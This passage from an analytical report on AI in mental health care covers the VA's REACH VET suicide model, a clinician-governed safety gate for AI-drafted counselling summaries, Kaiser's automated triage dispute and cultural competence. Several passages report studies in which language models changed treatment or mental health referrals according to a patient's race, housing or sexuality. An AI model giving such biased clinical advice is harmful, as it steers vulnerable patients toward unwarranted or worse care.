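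The VA sets the cut-off by rank rather than probability, so it knows roughly how many flags it will have to handle. But a veteran just below the cut-off gets no flag, however high their risk.

Clinicians were slow to act on the flags. In March 2017 they acknowledged 51% of them and tried to contact 43% of the flagged veterans, according to McCarthy's figures. By September 2021 both rates were 99%, and 89% of contact attempts succeeded. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams still made it hard to pursue veterans who didn't respond. A clinic that measures only how well its model predicts would miss these problems with follow-up.

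REACH VET seems to help in some ways. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared how flagged veterans and those just below the cut-off changed over six months, then made the same comparison for the years before the programme began. Entering the programme was associated with slightly more completed appointments, fewer psychiatric admissions and more new safety plans. After adjustment for age and sex, the share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt fell by about five percentage points more than expected, compared with only two before adjustment. The five-point figure is uncertain because it depends so much on the adjustment and veterans were not assigned to the programme at random.

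McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found none. Their two-year estimate is compatible with a range from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients. REACH VET may therefore save some lives even though no study so far has been able to show it.

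Part of the difficulty is that few of the veterans who die by suicide are on the list. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 patients died by suicide, but only 3.4 of them were among the 6,276 with the highest scores. Within 30 days, 0.054% of the high-risk group died by suicide, and 98.1% of the deaths occurred outside it. Because there were 35 times as many flags as deaths, at most 2.8% of the flags could have been correct, even if the model had flagged every patient who died by suicide.

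The model did better when Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths. Of the high-risk group, 5.2% attempted suicide or died by it within 30 days, though 85.5% of all attempts and deaths still happened outside the group. Outreach may have prevented some cases and made the model look less accurate than it was, but Harris and colleagues consider this effect minimal.

Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher who helped refine the model, told Government Executive that the VA could identify three times as many of the veterans who die by suicide, for the same money, by applying a different model only to recently hospitalized people. His research on this was still in progress.

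### Whom the veterans' model overlooked

A 2024 investigation by The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, found that the VA's suicide risk model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both linked to suicide among women veterans. According to The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), about one in three women tell their VA provider they have experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men.

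Miller said the VA had considered sexual trauma but found that other variables were stronger predictors. Even if that is true, women may still be worse served. Suppose women account for five in every 100 suicides in the data. A variable that identified one in five of the women's deaths would identify only one in 100 of all deaths, so developers who wanted a short list of strong predictors would drop it.

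Women made up 7% of the flagged veterans in McCarthy and colleagues' evaluation. Men die by suicide at a higher rate, so this doesn't prove bias. A fairer test would compare the share of women who died by suicide after the model flagged them, out of all women who died by suicide, with the same share for men. The VA declined to give The Fuller Project data on flagged veterans.

Clinician control does little to correct this sort of bias. A clinician can decide that a flagged man is in no danger, but she gets no prompt from REACH VET to call a woman it leaves off the list.

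The VA began using a new version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity, as *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports. Its developers drew on 650 predictors and the records of more than seven million veterans. They report that it identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. Harris and colleagues' figures describe the old model, so they are not evidence against the new one. The VA would need to repeat the outcome studies to find out whether better identification leads to fewer deaths.

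### Yang and Ha's safety gate

REACH VET works from health records. For software that drafts counselling summaries or predicts risk from what clients say, Yang and Ha (2026), in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, propose a workflow with seven stages:

1. The clinic takes in the session data and removes identifying details.
2. The AI produces a draft summary or a risk prediction.
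3. A safety gate checks the output.
4. A clinician reviews it.
5. The approved content enters the client's record.
6. The clinic monitors the software for errors and changes in performance.
7. The institution oversees the process, with a named clinical owner and a procedure for incidents.

The gate consists of seven checks for problems such as omitted suicide risk and unsupported diagnoses. The clinician can then approve the output, edit it, reject it or request additional assessment. She cannot dismiss content about suicide, violence, abuse, severe deterioration, withdrawal, intoxication or relapse without recording her reason.

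Yang and Ha write at one point that output may proceed to clinician review only if it has passed the checks. Taken literally, this would hide a dangerous draft from the person who could correct it. However, their worked example sends a failed draft to the clinician, and that is the only sensible way to read the rule.

Yang and Ha developed the checks partly by applying automated rules to 139 summaries of Korean counselling sessions. KoAlpaca, an older open model, had generated the summaries. At least one rule fired on 127 of them (91%). The rule for omitted words about self-harm or suicide fired on 8, the one for omitted trauma or violence on 21, and the one for unsupported content on 57. They stress that these are rule triggers, not confirmed errors, because no clinician checked which ones were right. The rule that fired most often, on 76 summaries, looks for medical wording and can flag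 a term such as "patient".

If a gate fired at the same rate in a clinic, a therapist with 25 drafts a week would find a warning on about 23 of them. She would soon treat warnings as routine. The suicide rule alone would fire once or twice a week, rarely enough for her to take each warning seriously. A clinic could therefore interrupt her with warnings about suicide, violence and other immediate dangers, and list wording problems beside the draft.

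The low count for the suicide rule is only partly reassuring, however. The 8 are out of all 139 summaries, presumably including many from sessions where nobody mentioned suicide. A rule that looks for particular words also misses indirect remarks, and Yang and Ha did not measure how many it missed.

They also set out five levels of deployment. A clinic moves up only when it has evidence from its own use of the software and approval from those responsible for governing the software.

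| Level | Permitted use | What the clinic needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offline research | Permission to use the data; nothing may reach clients or records |
| 1 | Supervised internal pilot | A fixed model version, a configured gate, trained reviewers and an audit log |
| 2 | Limited decision support | Local figures on accuracy, calibration, review burden and compliance with crisis procedures |
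| 3 | Routine supervised use | Monitoring that shows stable performance and an acceptable workload |
| 4 | Autonomous use | Not authorised on current evidence |

The levels include conditions for stopping as well as starting. At level 1, for example, a clinic should stop if the software repeatedly omits high-risk information. Yang and Ha give no number for "repeatedly" or for most of their other limits, and leave each institution to set its own tolerance.

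A small clinic would find it hard to reach Level 2 with a tool that predicts suicide attempts. At the rate in the constructed example, a practice with 500 clients would see two or three attempts a year, far too few to estimate the tool's sensitivity. The clinic could more easily test whether draft summaries preserve what clients say about suicide, since such remarks are much more common than attempts.

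Nobody has tested the framework in practice. Yang and Ha ran no trial with clinicians or clients, and they say their work does not establish safety or effectiveness.

### The bereaved client's remark at the gate

The original summary about the bereaved woman included "possible psychosis" and left out her remark that she is a burden to her children. The table applies the seven checks to that summary.

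| Check | What sets it off | The bereaved client's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Source consistency | A claim that the source doesn't support | "Possible psychosis" sets it off |
| Self-harm or suicide | The draft omits or minimises a sign of danger | The missing remark should set it off, but a keyword rule may not |
| Violence, abuse or trauma | The draft omits or softens relevant content | No problem |
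| Addiction | The draft omits or minimises relapse, withdrawal or craving | No problem |
| Overdiagnosis | A diagnosis that no clinician has confirmed, or stigmatising language | "Possible psychosis" sets it off |
| Privacy | Names or unapproved transcript text | No problem |
| Completeness | A missing section or an unusual length | A missing section on risk sets it off |

In Yang and Ha's similar worked example, a client hints at hopelessness, being unable to continue and family burden, but the summary mentions only anxiety and poor sleep. The gate detects the omission. Whether real software would catch the woman's remark depends on how it searches. "I'm a burden to my children" contains no word for suicide or self-harm, so a search for such words would miss it. Adding "burden" to the search list would catch it but would also flag clients who complain about the burden of paperwork. A language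 model might distinguish these remarks more reliably, but the clinic would have to test it on indirect remarks like hers.

If the suicide check failed, the label "possible psychosis" would still trigger a warning on the draft, but the warning would direct the clinician to the wrong sentence. She might delete the label, think she had dealt with the problem and approve the rest. The gate should therefore list the checks that found nothing as well as those that raised a warning, and state that a suicide check that finds nothing doesn't mean the client is safe.

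If the clinician does notice the omission, she needs to edit the summary and request additional assessment, which here means asking the woman what she meant by "burden" and whether she has thought about suicide. Under the framework, the final record would keep the approved summary, the gate's flag, the reviewer's name, the time and any follow-up. Storing the clinician's finding beside the flag would be fairer to the woman, so that nobody later mistakes the flag for a conclusion about her suicide risk.

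The gate controls what enters the record, but it usually runs after the client has gone home, and it cannot make anyone call her.

### Triage and the Kaiser complaint

Software can influence care before a client has a clinician. In its July 2026 complaint about Kaiser Permanente, the National Union of Healthcare Workers objects to an "e-visit" in which people who think they may have anxiety or depression answer a multiple-choice questionnaire. The union says the tool then "automatically and instantaneously" recommends care. CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) reports that the recommendations can include virtual therapy, health education classes and self-care apps. The union says it has seen no evidence that a licensed mental health clinician reviews the answers before the recommendation appears.

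Kaiser replied that the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity" and that licensed professionals make the clinical decisions. It added that patients can call a number displayed during the e-visit and that the tool is only one way to get care. In a 2025 blog post, Kaiser said that a health professional reviews patients' answers and that patients get a response within four hours. The union says recommendations arrive almost immediately, too soon for anyone to have read the answers.

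Parts of both accounts could be true. A questionnaire that follows fixed rules may not count as AI, but it can still direct people to care without a clinician. A professional might also read the answers within four hours of an automatic recommendation, but only after the patient had seen it and perhaps acted on it. Time-stamped records could settle much of this by showing when the tool issued each recommendation, when a clinician opened the answers, and how often she changed the result.

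Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist on the union's bargaining committee, told CalMatters that people with depression commonly minimise their symptoms. She and her colleagues say that before Kaiser changed its triage system in 2023, licensed clinicians took brief histories by phone, screened for self-harm and could notice a patient's tone of voice. She now typically sees patients about two weeks after triage and says that their symptoms have become much more serious. Her account is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the change. She sees only the patients triage sends her, and the union was negotiating a contract with Kaiser at the time.

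The National Union of Healthcare Workers also objects to how Kaiser handles phone calls. In *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators to triage* (2025), union president Sophia Mendoza complains that Kaiser sends a patient with a sore throat to a nurse but one with severe depression to a telephone representative. If she is right, removing the software would not return triage to clinicians.

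The 2026 complaint says the practices affect thousands of patients a week and includes screenshots of automatic referrals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*. The union wants California's Department of Managed Health Care to stop the practices and impose further financial penalties. The department said in July 2026 that it was investigating.

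Whatever the department finds, the narrower approval rule suggested earlier would suit an e-visit. A clinician would read a patient's answers only when the software was about to send that patient to an app. She would still miss some people who hide their symptoms, but she could call those whose answers seemed inconsistent.

### When no clinician is on duty

Yang and Ha require "immediate clinician review" of a draft that omits a sign of suicide risk, followed by escalation under the local crisis protocol. Each clinic has to decide who reviews these drafts when it is closed. A clinic open 40 hours a week is closed 76% of the time. If the 1,035 flags in the constructed example were spread evenly over the year, about 20 would arrive each week, 15 of them while the clinic was closed. A true case would arrive during those closed hours about once every 12 days.

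REACH VET largely avoids this problem because it produces a monthly list and is not meant to detect immediate emergencies. The VA runs a separate 24-hour crisis line. The VA says that 96% of veterans identified as at risk by its routine screening completed a follow-up evaluation within 24 hours, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *VA Reports Record Levels of Veteran Suicide Risk Screening and Follow-Up Evaluations* (2026). That is fast for a system of its size, but someone in immediate danger needs help sooner.

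In a trial of a treatment app for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance, the app's weekly surveys set off 12 risk alerts from 11 participants during treatment. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* reports that study clinicians phoned after each alert and reached all but one participant within hours. They judged everyone they reached to be at low risk of a suicide attempt in the near future. A research team can manage 12 alerts over several months, but 15 every week outside working hours would require a paid rota.

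An organisation that chooses to collect warnings at night should make sure someone answers them. It would be unreasonable to assign that duty by default to the client's therapist, who cannot be available around the clock. A large service can pay for an on-call clinician. A smaller one could contract with a crisis service, if clients agree to share the warning and enough of their record to explain it. A therapist in private practice may have neither option. Switching off risk monitoring between sessions would then be safer than receiving warnings that she won't read until she is back at work.

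Switching off monitoring can remove useful warnings, since an alert read on Monday may still help someone who is in danger on Tuesday. If a clinic keeps monitoring clients but nobody reads their answers at night, it has to tell them so plainly. Otherwise, a client who types that he wants to die may believe that he has asked someone for help.

Software can show the patient a crisis number without waiting for a clinician's approval, because the number does little harm to someone who doesn't need it. This is a useful minimum, but the patient may not call. Software should not send the police or an ambulance on its own. At the accuracy in the constructed example, about 24 of every 25 visits would be to people who were not going to attempt suicide, and some of them might stop telling their therapists the truth.

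Suppose the bereaved woman's session ends at 5:00 on a Friday, and the software flags the missing remark at 5:20, after her clinician has left. An on-call colleague could read that part of the transcript in a minute. The remark alone justifies a phone call that evening but not an ambulance, and the clinic needs to have decided beforehand who will make the call.

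## Cultural competence in the model, the interface and the clinician

The colleague who phones the bereaved woman on Friday evening will ask about her remark that she is a burden to her children. Someone also has to interpret her remark that her dead mother speaks to her at night. Whether that is a sign of illness depends partly on what such experiences mean in her family, faith and language. Cultural competence is the knowledge and skill needed to assess and treat people in light of their culture, language and circumstances. Clinicians need it themselves, and software can help or hinder them through what the model writes and what the screen prompts them to ask.

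### Humility, translation and equal error rates

Of the three other ideas that overlap with cultural competence, cultural humility is the closest. Two American physicians, Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García, set it out in *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence* (1998). They argued that clinicians never finish learning about culture and should keep examining their own assumptions, reduce the imbalance of power between themselves and their patients, and work with the communities they serve. A therapist who knows that many Muslims fast during Ramadan can raise the subject when she plans a Muslim client's meals or medication, but if she practices cultural humility, she won't assume that the client fasts.

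Translation can lose a word's meaning. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe use *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", as an idiom of distress, a way in which people in a community express suffering. It can accompany anxiety, depression and physical complaints. The translation is correct, but an English-speaking therapist might take it to mean a harmless habit of worrying over details.

Developers often test a tool for fairness by comparing its error rates across groups, but equal rates can hide a failure that affects only some members of one group. Suppose software screens 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Shona speakers, and 100 people in each group have depression. In both groups it catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. The 20 English speakers it misses have little in common, but the 20 Shona speakers it misses all used the idiom "thinking too much." An audit would find that the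 tool treats the groups equally, even though it missed every depressed Shona speaker who used that idiom.

The audit could be even more misleading, because it depends on clinicians to label who has depression. If they also misread the idiom, they will record those 20 Shona speakers as healthy. The audit will then count only 80 true cases among the Shona speakers, all of them caught, and the tool's measured sensitivity will be 100% for Shona speakers and 80% for English speakers. A developer could find the first problem by sorting missed cases by the words clients used. Finding the second requires people who understand the idiom to label the cases.

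### What the Cultural Formulation Interview asks

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the *DSM-5* (2013), includes a set of 16 questions called the Cultural Formulation Interview. They cover four topics:

- *The problem.* The clinician asks what brings the client in, how he would describe it to family or friends, and what troubles him most about it.
- *Causes, context and support.* She asks why he thinks it is happening, what people close to him think, what makes it better or worse, and whether any part of his background or identity makes a difference to it.
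- *Past coping and help.* She asks what he has done on his own, what help he has sought, including from healers or religious figures, and what got in the way.
- *Help now.* She asks what he would find useful, what others have suggested, and whether he worries that he and she will misunderstand each other.

In the interview, the clinician asks the client what he believes because people in the same group interpret illness differently, so she cannot infer his beliefs from his ethnicity or religion. If 60% of a church's members regarded hearing from the dead as a blessing, a clinician who assumed this of every member would be wrong about 40% of them. The manual recommends the questions for clients of any background, so the clinician also doesn't have to decide which clients to ask about their culture.

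A field trial tested the interview in six countries. Lewis-Fernández, Aggarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Feasibility, acceptability and clinical utility of the Cultural Formulation Interview*, report that patients and clinicians generally found it feasible, acceptable and useful. Clinicians rated its feasibility lower than patients did, but their ratings rose after their first interview. These opinions don't show whether the interview leads to better diagnoses.

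### How a patient's background changes a model's advice

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested medical language models for demographic bias. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details identical, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). TechTarget reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the researchers compared each recommendation with a baseline from physicians and with the same model's answer to the case without a patient background.

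UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that AI models were much more likely to send patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations, even without a clinical need. TechTarget reports that, for some LGBTQIA+ labels, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as warranted. The models also offered high-income patients more CT and MRI scans.

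Only the background varied, so the test gives good evidence that the label itself changed the advice. Some changes may be justified, since a doctor may have good reason to keep a homeless patient in hospital longer. The comparison with physicians helps separate justified changes from bias. The two institutions' summaries differ on how common the changes were. Mount Sinai says that models "occasionally" altered their decisions, while UCSF says that recommendations often changed. A clinic should ask how large the effect is for its own clients, because a small average can hide a sevenfold increase for one group.

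A psychotherapy client is already in mental health care, so the closest equivalent would be an inflated risk score or a recommendation for more intensive treatment. The models also date from before April 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Instructions to avoid bias reduced it in only 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF.

A smaller study, *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), presented ten psychiatric cases, covering five diagnoses, to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a model adapted for medicine. Each case had three versions, one that gave no race, one that implied the patient was African American and one that said so. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist examined the 120 answers. The models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was African American, though their diagnoses changed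 very little.

These numbers imply that each model answered each version of a case only once. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, the pattern suggests that a clinician who checks only the diagnosis could approve a biased treatment plan. Deleting the client's race from the record would not be enough to prevent bias, because the models also responded to hints of it. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least, so a clinic cannot assume that a model marketed for medicine is fairer.

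Other studies have found less bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of race and ethnicity, which had mixed results. One found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups. Another found little bias within ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, but unequal outcomes when researchers applied it to real-world data. Clinics therefore still need to check their own records for unequal outcomes, even when a model has shown little bias in testing.

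Results also vary between models. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* cites research in which models' accuracy at identifying depression in written cases ranged from near chance to near perfect. A clinic that changes its model should repeat its fairness tests as well as its accuracy tests.

A model could pass all these comparisons by giving every client the same advice. But if that advice assumes that adults should live apart from their parents, it will suit some clients much better than others.

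### Supervisors rate ChatGPT's cultural competence

Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer (2026), in *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, tested something closer to cultural competence. They configured a version of ChatGPT to act as a family therapist and supplied it with textbooks, ethical guidelines and literature on cross-cultural work. A 24-year-old graduate student in Istanbul chatted with it for an hour about communication problems with her partner. Twelve experienced supervisors of family therapists then rated the transcript without being told that the therapist was software, though one of them guessed.

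The chatbot averaged 3.85 for cultural competence on a scale from 1 to 6. With only 12 raters and the published spread of their scores, the true average could plausibly be about half a point higher or lower, so it is not clearly above the midpoint of 3.5. One supervisor wanted more exploration of the client's cultural context. Another suggested asking whether the client's habit of not being demanding came from how she had learned to behave as a woman. Culture in this sense includes what people expect of each other in ordinary relationships, as well as religion and ethnicity.

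The study had one client, one transcript and no human therapist for comparison. Ten of the 12 supervisors thought the therapist had no more than 500 hours of experience, but a human beginner might have scored the same or lower. The client gave her experience the highest possible rating and wanted longer answers, so her satisfaction alone would not have revealed the supervisors' view that the therapist was too active and left her too little room.

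Erdem and colleagues told the model to avoid quick assumptions and follow the client's pace, and gave it examples of how to do so. It still mirrored, validated and replied quickly, which they attribute to the base model's tendency to keep users engaged. Giving a model books about culture may therefore improve what it can write about culture without making it ask more questions. The same weakness matters in software that only drafts notes, because a summary cannot include context that nobody explored in the session.

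### Languages other than English

A tool's accuracy in English is weak evidence of its accuracy in another language. Mohamed (2026), in *Strengthening mental health care in Somalia through artificial intelligence*, warns that models may perform inconsistently in Somali, which has relatively little digital text and multiple dialects, and may miss Somali expressions of distress.

Studies outside English-speaking countries don't necessarily test for this. Erdem and colleagues worked in Istanbul but did not compare languages. Yang and Ha's warnings on Korean counselling summaries were not checked, so they are also weak evidence of how well the model understood Korean.

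A direct test would start with recorded sessions in the client's language. Clinicians who speak both languages would list the remarks that matter, including idioms, before seeing any AI output. The software would then produce one summary from the original transcript and another from an English translation, and the clinicians would count the listed remarks that each summary omitted or misread. Comparing the counts would show whether errors come from the translation or from the summarizing.

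The clinic needs someone to ask the client what she meant, with an interpreter if necessary. Translating a summary back into her language and comparing it with what she said can miss a misunderstanding. "Thinking too much" translates back into *kufungisisa*, for example, but the therapist who read the English version may still have misunderstood it.

### YAQIN, an app for Muslim women in the UK

Designers can reduce misunderstandings by working with the people who will use the software. Zaraket and Mougenot (2026) describe YAQIN, an app for Muslim women in the UK who are in therapy or considering it. They began by interviewing seven Muslim women and seven experts, including psychotherapists, counsellors and a researcher who is also an Islamic scholar.

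Human therapists can also give advice that doesn't fit a client's life. When one woman was discussing how to set boundaries with her mother, her therapist suggested that she move out. The woman said this was not the right thing to do in Islam and didn't make sense anyway. A culturally competent therapist could still have helped her set boundaries, but would have looked for ones she could keep while living at home.

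Most of the women preferred a Muslim therapist, but both clients and experts thought a therapist of any background could help if she treated the client's faith as meaningful. This favours humility over matching clients and therapists by religion, which many services could not arrange anyway.

The YAQIN chatbot replies with an empathetic reflection, a psychological explanation, a passage from the Quran with commentary, and a question. The app also has a journal, and clients can choose entries or summaries to share with their therapists. The chatbot alone is not decision support, but the material clients share could inform a clinician's judgement. In an invented example, a student called Lina cannot explain to her therapist why supplication (personal prayer) calms her before exams. The app describes it as a recitation linked to breathing, which gives the therapist a way to include it in treatment.

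Zaraket and Mougenot tested much less than they designed. Four women tried an early version of the chatbot in a single session of about 45 minutes, and one of the experts tried it separately. That version lacked the retrieval system that later let the app draw on Islamic texts and journal entries. The women found the replies caring and liked having the verses explained. They wanted more practical suggestions, and one asked for spoken replies and more languages. The test did not include sharing entries with a therapist, which existed only as a screen design.

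The project therefore shows that a few women found the tone acceptable and thought the chatbot could help them prepare for therapy, but it provides no evidence that therapy went better. Zaraket and Mougenot write that the app improved Lina's communication with her therapist, but Lina is a persona they created from their interviews. The women they interviewed had an average age under 22, and most were students. An older woman who came to Britain as a refugee might want something quite different.

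Their evidence of need is also inconsistent. They give 2.6% in one place as the share of all Muslims in England who completed a referred course of mental health care, and in another as the share of Muslim clients who did, which is a very different claim. The case of the woman whose therapist told her to leave home is better evidence for the app than either figure.

The most promising idea came from the test participants, who wanted to choose how much religious content the chatbot used. Zaraket and Mougenot added a setting with light, moderate and deep options to the final design. Clients can now state their preference, so the software doesn't have to infer it from their religion. However, a therapist could wrongly take "light" to mean that faith is unimportant to the client, when some devout people may just not want scripture from a chatbot.

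### The roadmap for Somalia

Mohamed, a psychiatrist in Mogadishu, writes about a health system with few specialists and unreliable records. Nurses, general practitioners and community health workers provide much of Somalia's mental health care. He would first pilot AI-assisted screening, decision support for these non-specialists, and software that helps psychiatrists consult remotely.

He proposes five phases:

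1. Build the infrastructure, including electricity, internet access and electronic records, and set rules for AI.
2. Test selected tools in urban and rural facilities.
3. Train the workforce to use them.
4. Evaluate whether they are effective, safe, acceptable, fair and worth their cost.
5. Expand the successful ones nationally.

Mohamed wants patients, families, clinicians and community leaders to help design the tools, along with trusted traditional and religious healers where appropriate. Somalis may explain distress through jinn (spirits) or *sihr* (sorcery). He argues that software should recognise such explanations respectfully, without treating them as clinical diagnoses or letting them delay assessment.

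Suppose a man tells a nurse that a jinn keeps him awake. Under this approach, the software would record his explanation in his own words, without labelling it a delusion. It would also prompt the nurse to ask how long he has slept badly, whether he is frightened and whether he has thought of harming himself. It would prompt these questions even though belief in jinn is common, because he could share a belief with his neighbours and also be seriously ill.

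The roadmap is a proposal. Mohamed reports no test of any tool and says that the possible benefits are not established outcomes in Somalia. He leaves numerical targets to be set after researchers have measured current conditions, which is sensible but makes the milestones hard to judge now. If facilities test tools in the second phase and train staff in the third, the first patients will have clinicians who are still learning how the software fails. Mohamed allows phases to overlap, and facilities should train pilot staff before testing begins.

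YAQIN's designers built a working chatbot quickly by choosing a narrow group and asking a few of its members what they wanted. Mohamed would collect far more evidence before wide use, including whether access, performance and harms differ by sex, age, region and displacement. Both are forms of local adaptation, but a chatbot designed with its users can still fail women outside the group consulted, and a careful national plan can take years to help anyone.

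### How many clients a subgroup test needs

Testing a tool separately for each group and language requires many clients. Suppose a service wants to know what proportion of Somali-speaking women with depression its software detects. The service finds 30 women with depression, and the software detects 24 of them, or 80%. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. If one in ten women screened has depression, the service had to assess 300 women thoroughly to find those 30.

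The number of assessments needed multiplies when groups overlap. Two languages, two sexes and three age bands make 12 groups, which would require 3,600 full assessments to reach the same modest precision in each. A single clinic can't do this, but several services could pool their results, or a developer could be required to publish results by language before selling the tool.

Small services can still learn from individual errors. If three Somali-speaking clients say their summaries got the same expression wrong, the clinic should correct the problem without waiting for a statistically significant result. It can add the expression to its test cases and tell clinicians to ask clients about it.

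### Training tools for clinicians

AI can also help clinicians practise with simulated clients from different backgrounds. Zaraket and Mougenot describe a chatbot that gives trainees feedback on empathy, listening and cross-cultural understanding after a simulated consultation. Its simulated patients have no body language and are too agreeable. A trainee who practises with them could come to expect every client to accept her suggestions, but a real client may agree to move out of her mother's house only to be polite, and then never return to therapy.

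Trainees can also learn stereotypes from simulated clients. *PsychBench* (Keough, 2026) compares 28,800 patient profiles from four language models, 60 per model in each of 120 demographic groups, with two large American health surveys. This comparison is useful because a single simulated patient may be believable even when the whole set is wrong. If nearly every simulated patient from one community had depression, a trainee would come to expect it there, even though no single conversation seemed suspicious. Keough describes the accuracy of such simulations across whole populations as largely untested.

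Onah (2024), in *Dealing with Bias in Artificial Intelligence Driven Psychotherapy Tools*, proposes cultural competence training to help clinicians recognise bias in AI tools. The proposal is reasonable, but Onah offers no trial showing that the training works. A trial could give trained and untrained therapists the same drafts, some with misread idioms and some with correct descriptions of unfamiliar beliefs. The drafts should include both because training that made therapists suspicious of every mention of culture could lead them to delete accurate lines.

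### When tailoring becomes stereotyping

Software that adapts to a client's culture may treat her as a typical member of a group. Zaraket and Mougenot themselves cite reviews warning that checklist models of cultural competence can reinforce stereotypes. If software adds religious advice to a client's treatment plan because she is listed as Muslim, the advice may offend her if she has left the faith or fears that her family will read the plan.

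The software can meet much of this objection by asking the client, letting her choose whether to discuss religion, and leaving the field blank if she doesn't answer. But clinicians still need some general knowledge about groups, which is most useful for suggesting what to ask. A therapist who has never heard of religious obsessive-compulsive disorder may not think to ask whether a client's prayers comfort her or whether she repeats them for hours because she fears she made a mistake. Such knowledge is most dangerous when the therapist uses it to assume the client's answer.

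That example also shows a risk in trying too hard to be respectful. Zaraket and Mougenot refined the chatbot to treat faith as a source of resilience rather than an illness. This is probably a good default for most of its intended users, but praising a client for praying could worsen compulsions that take a religious form. Similarly, a clinician who decides that hearing voices is normal in a client's culture may miss a psychosis that the client's own family recognises as illness.

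Instructions meant to make a model culturally sensitive can lead it to stereotype. Zaraket and Mougenot cite early research in which telling a model to attend to users' cultural backgrounds made its replies seem more empathetic and appropriate. But a reply can seem appropriate because it fits what readers expect of a group. Researchers should also test whether such instructions make the model worse for people who differ from the group's average, such as a young Somali man who does not believe in jinn.

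### When the clinician shares the bias

Clinician control relies on the clinician to recognise cultural errors, but she may make the same errors herself. The therapist who advised the Muslim woman to move out did so without AI. If an AI treatment plan contained the same advice, that therapist would probably approve it, and the clinic would record the plan as professionally reviewed.

Cooper and colleagues argue that psychologists are professionally obliged to check AI output for cultural and discriminatory assumptions. They give the example of presence in therapy, which may mean steady eye contact in one culture and listening without a constant gaze in another. A therapist who knows only the first convention could mistake a client's lowered eyes for avoidance. If software trained on notes that reflect the same convention also labeled the client "avoidant", she would become more confident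 without having any better evidence.

A model may also contain more information about a client's culture than the clinician has. A therapist in a small English town may know nothing of Somali beliefs about jinn, whereas a language model can describe them in seconds. That description may come from outsiders' writing and cannot establish what this client believes, but it could help the therapist ask a better question than she would have thought of. A nurse in Somalia, by contrast, may understand exactly what a patient means by a jinn but have little psychiatric training, so she might benefit most from prompts about symptoms and danger.

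This objection weakens the claim that clinicians should control diagnosis because they understand clients better. It weakens the argument from accountability less. But one clinician's approval is not enough for a clinic to rely on to catch cultural errors.

The clinic can add checks that don't depend on the clinician's assumptions. When a draft lists alternative readings of a client's remark, it can include some the clinician might not know. The client can see how the note describes her and correct it. An interpreter or colleague who knows the community can review difficult cases, with the client's consent if the clinic needs to share her details. The clinic can also compare how often its clinicians accept psychiatric labels for clients of different backgrounds. A difference would not prove bias, since the groups may have different problems, but the clinic would know which records to reread.

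These checks have limits too. A client may be reluctant to contradict her therapist, and a colleague from her country may belong to a different class or religious tradition, or disapprove of hers. The client's account should therefore carry more weight than a colleague's opinion of what people like her believe.

### Is the dead mother's voice a symptom?

Hearing a dead relative is common enough that the bereaved woman's remark cannot, by itself, establish an illness. For *The Hallucinations of Widowhood* (1971), the doctor Dewi Rees interviewed 293 widowed people in mid-Wales. Nearly half had sensed their dead spouse in some way, and about 13% had heard them speak. Most had told nobody. The figures are old, come from one part of Wales and cover only the loss of a spouse, so they are a poor guide to how many bereaved daughters hear their mothers. They do show that the experience isn't confined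 to distant cultures or to people with a psychotic disorder.

People still interpret the experience differently. The *DSM-5* notes that in some cultures, religious visions and voices are a normal part of religious experience. Onah describes African grief therapies in which burial rites help mourners take on a new identity and healing may involve the whole community. A woman from such a tradition might regard her mother's voice as part of a continuing relationship, and so might an atheist from Swansea who misses her mother.

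The rewritten summary already records her words and leaves the explanation open. The software could add that hearing the dead is common in grief, and suggest two questions adapted from the Cultural Formulation Interview: how she would describe these nights to her family, and what they would think was happening. It should not infer her culture from her name.

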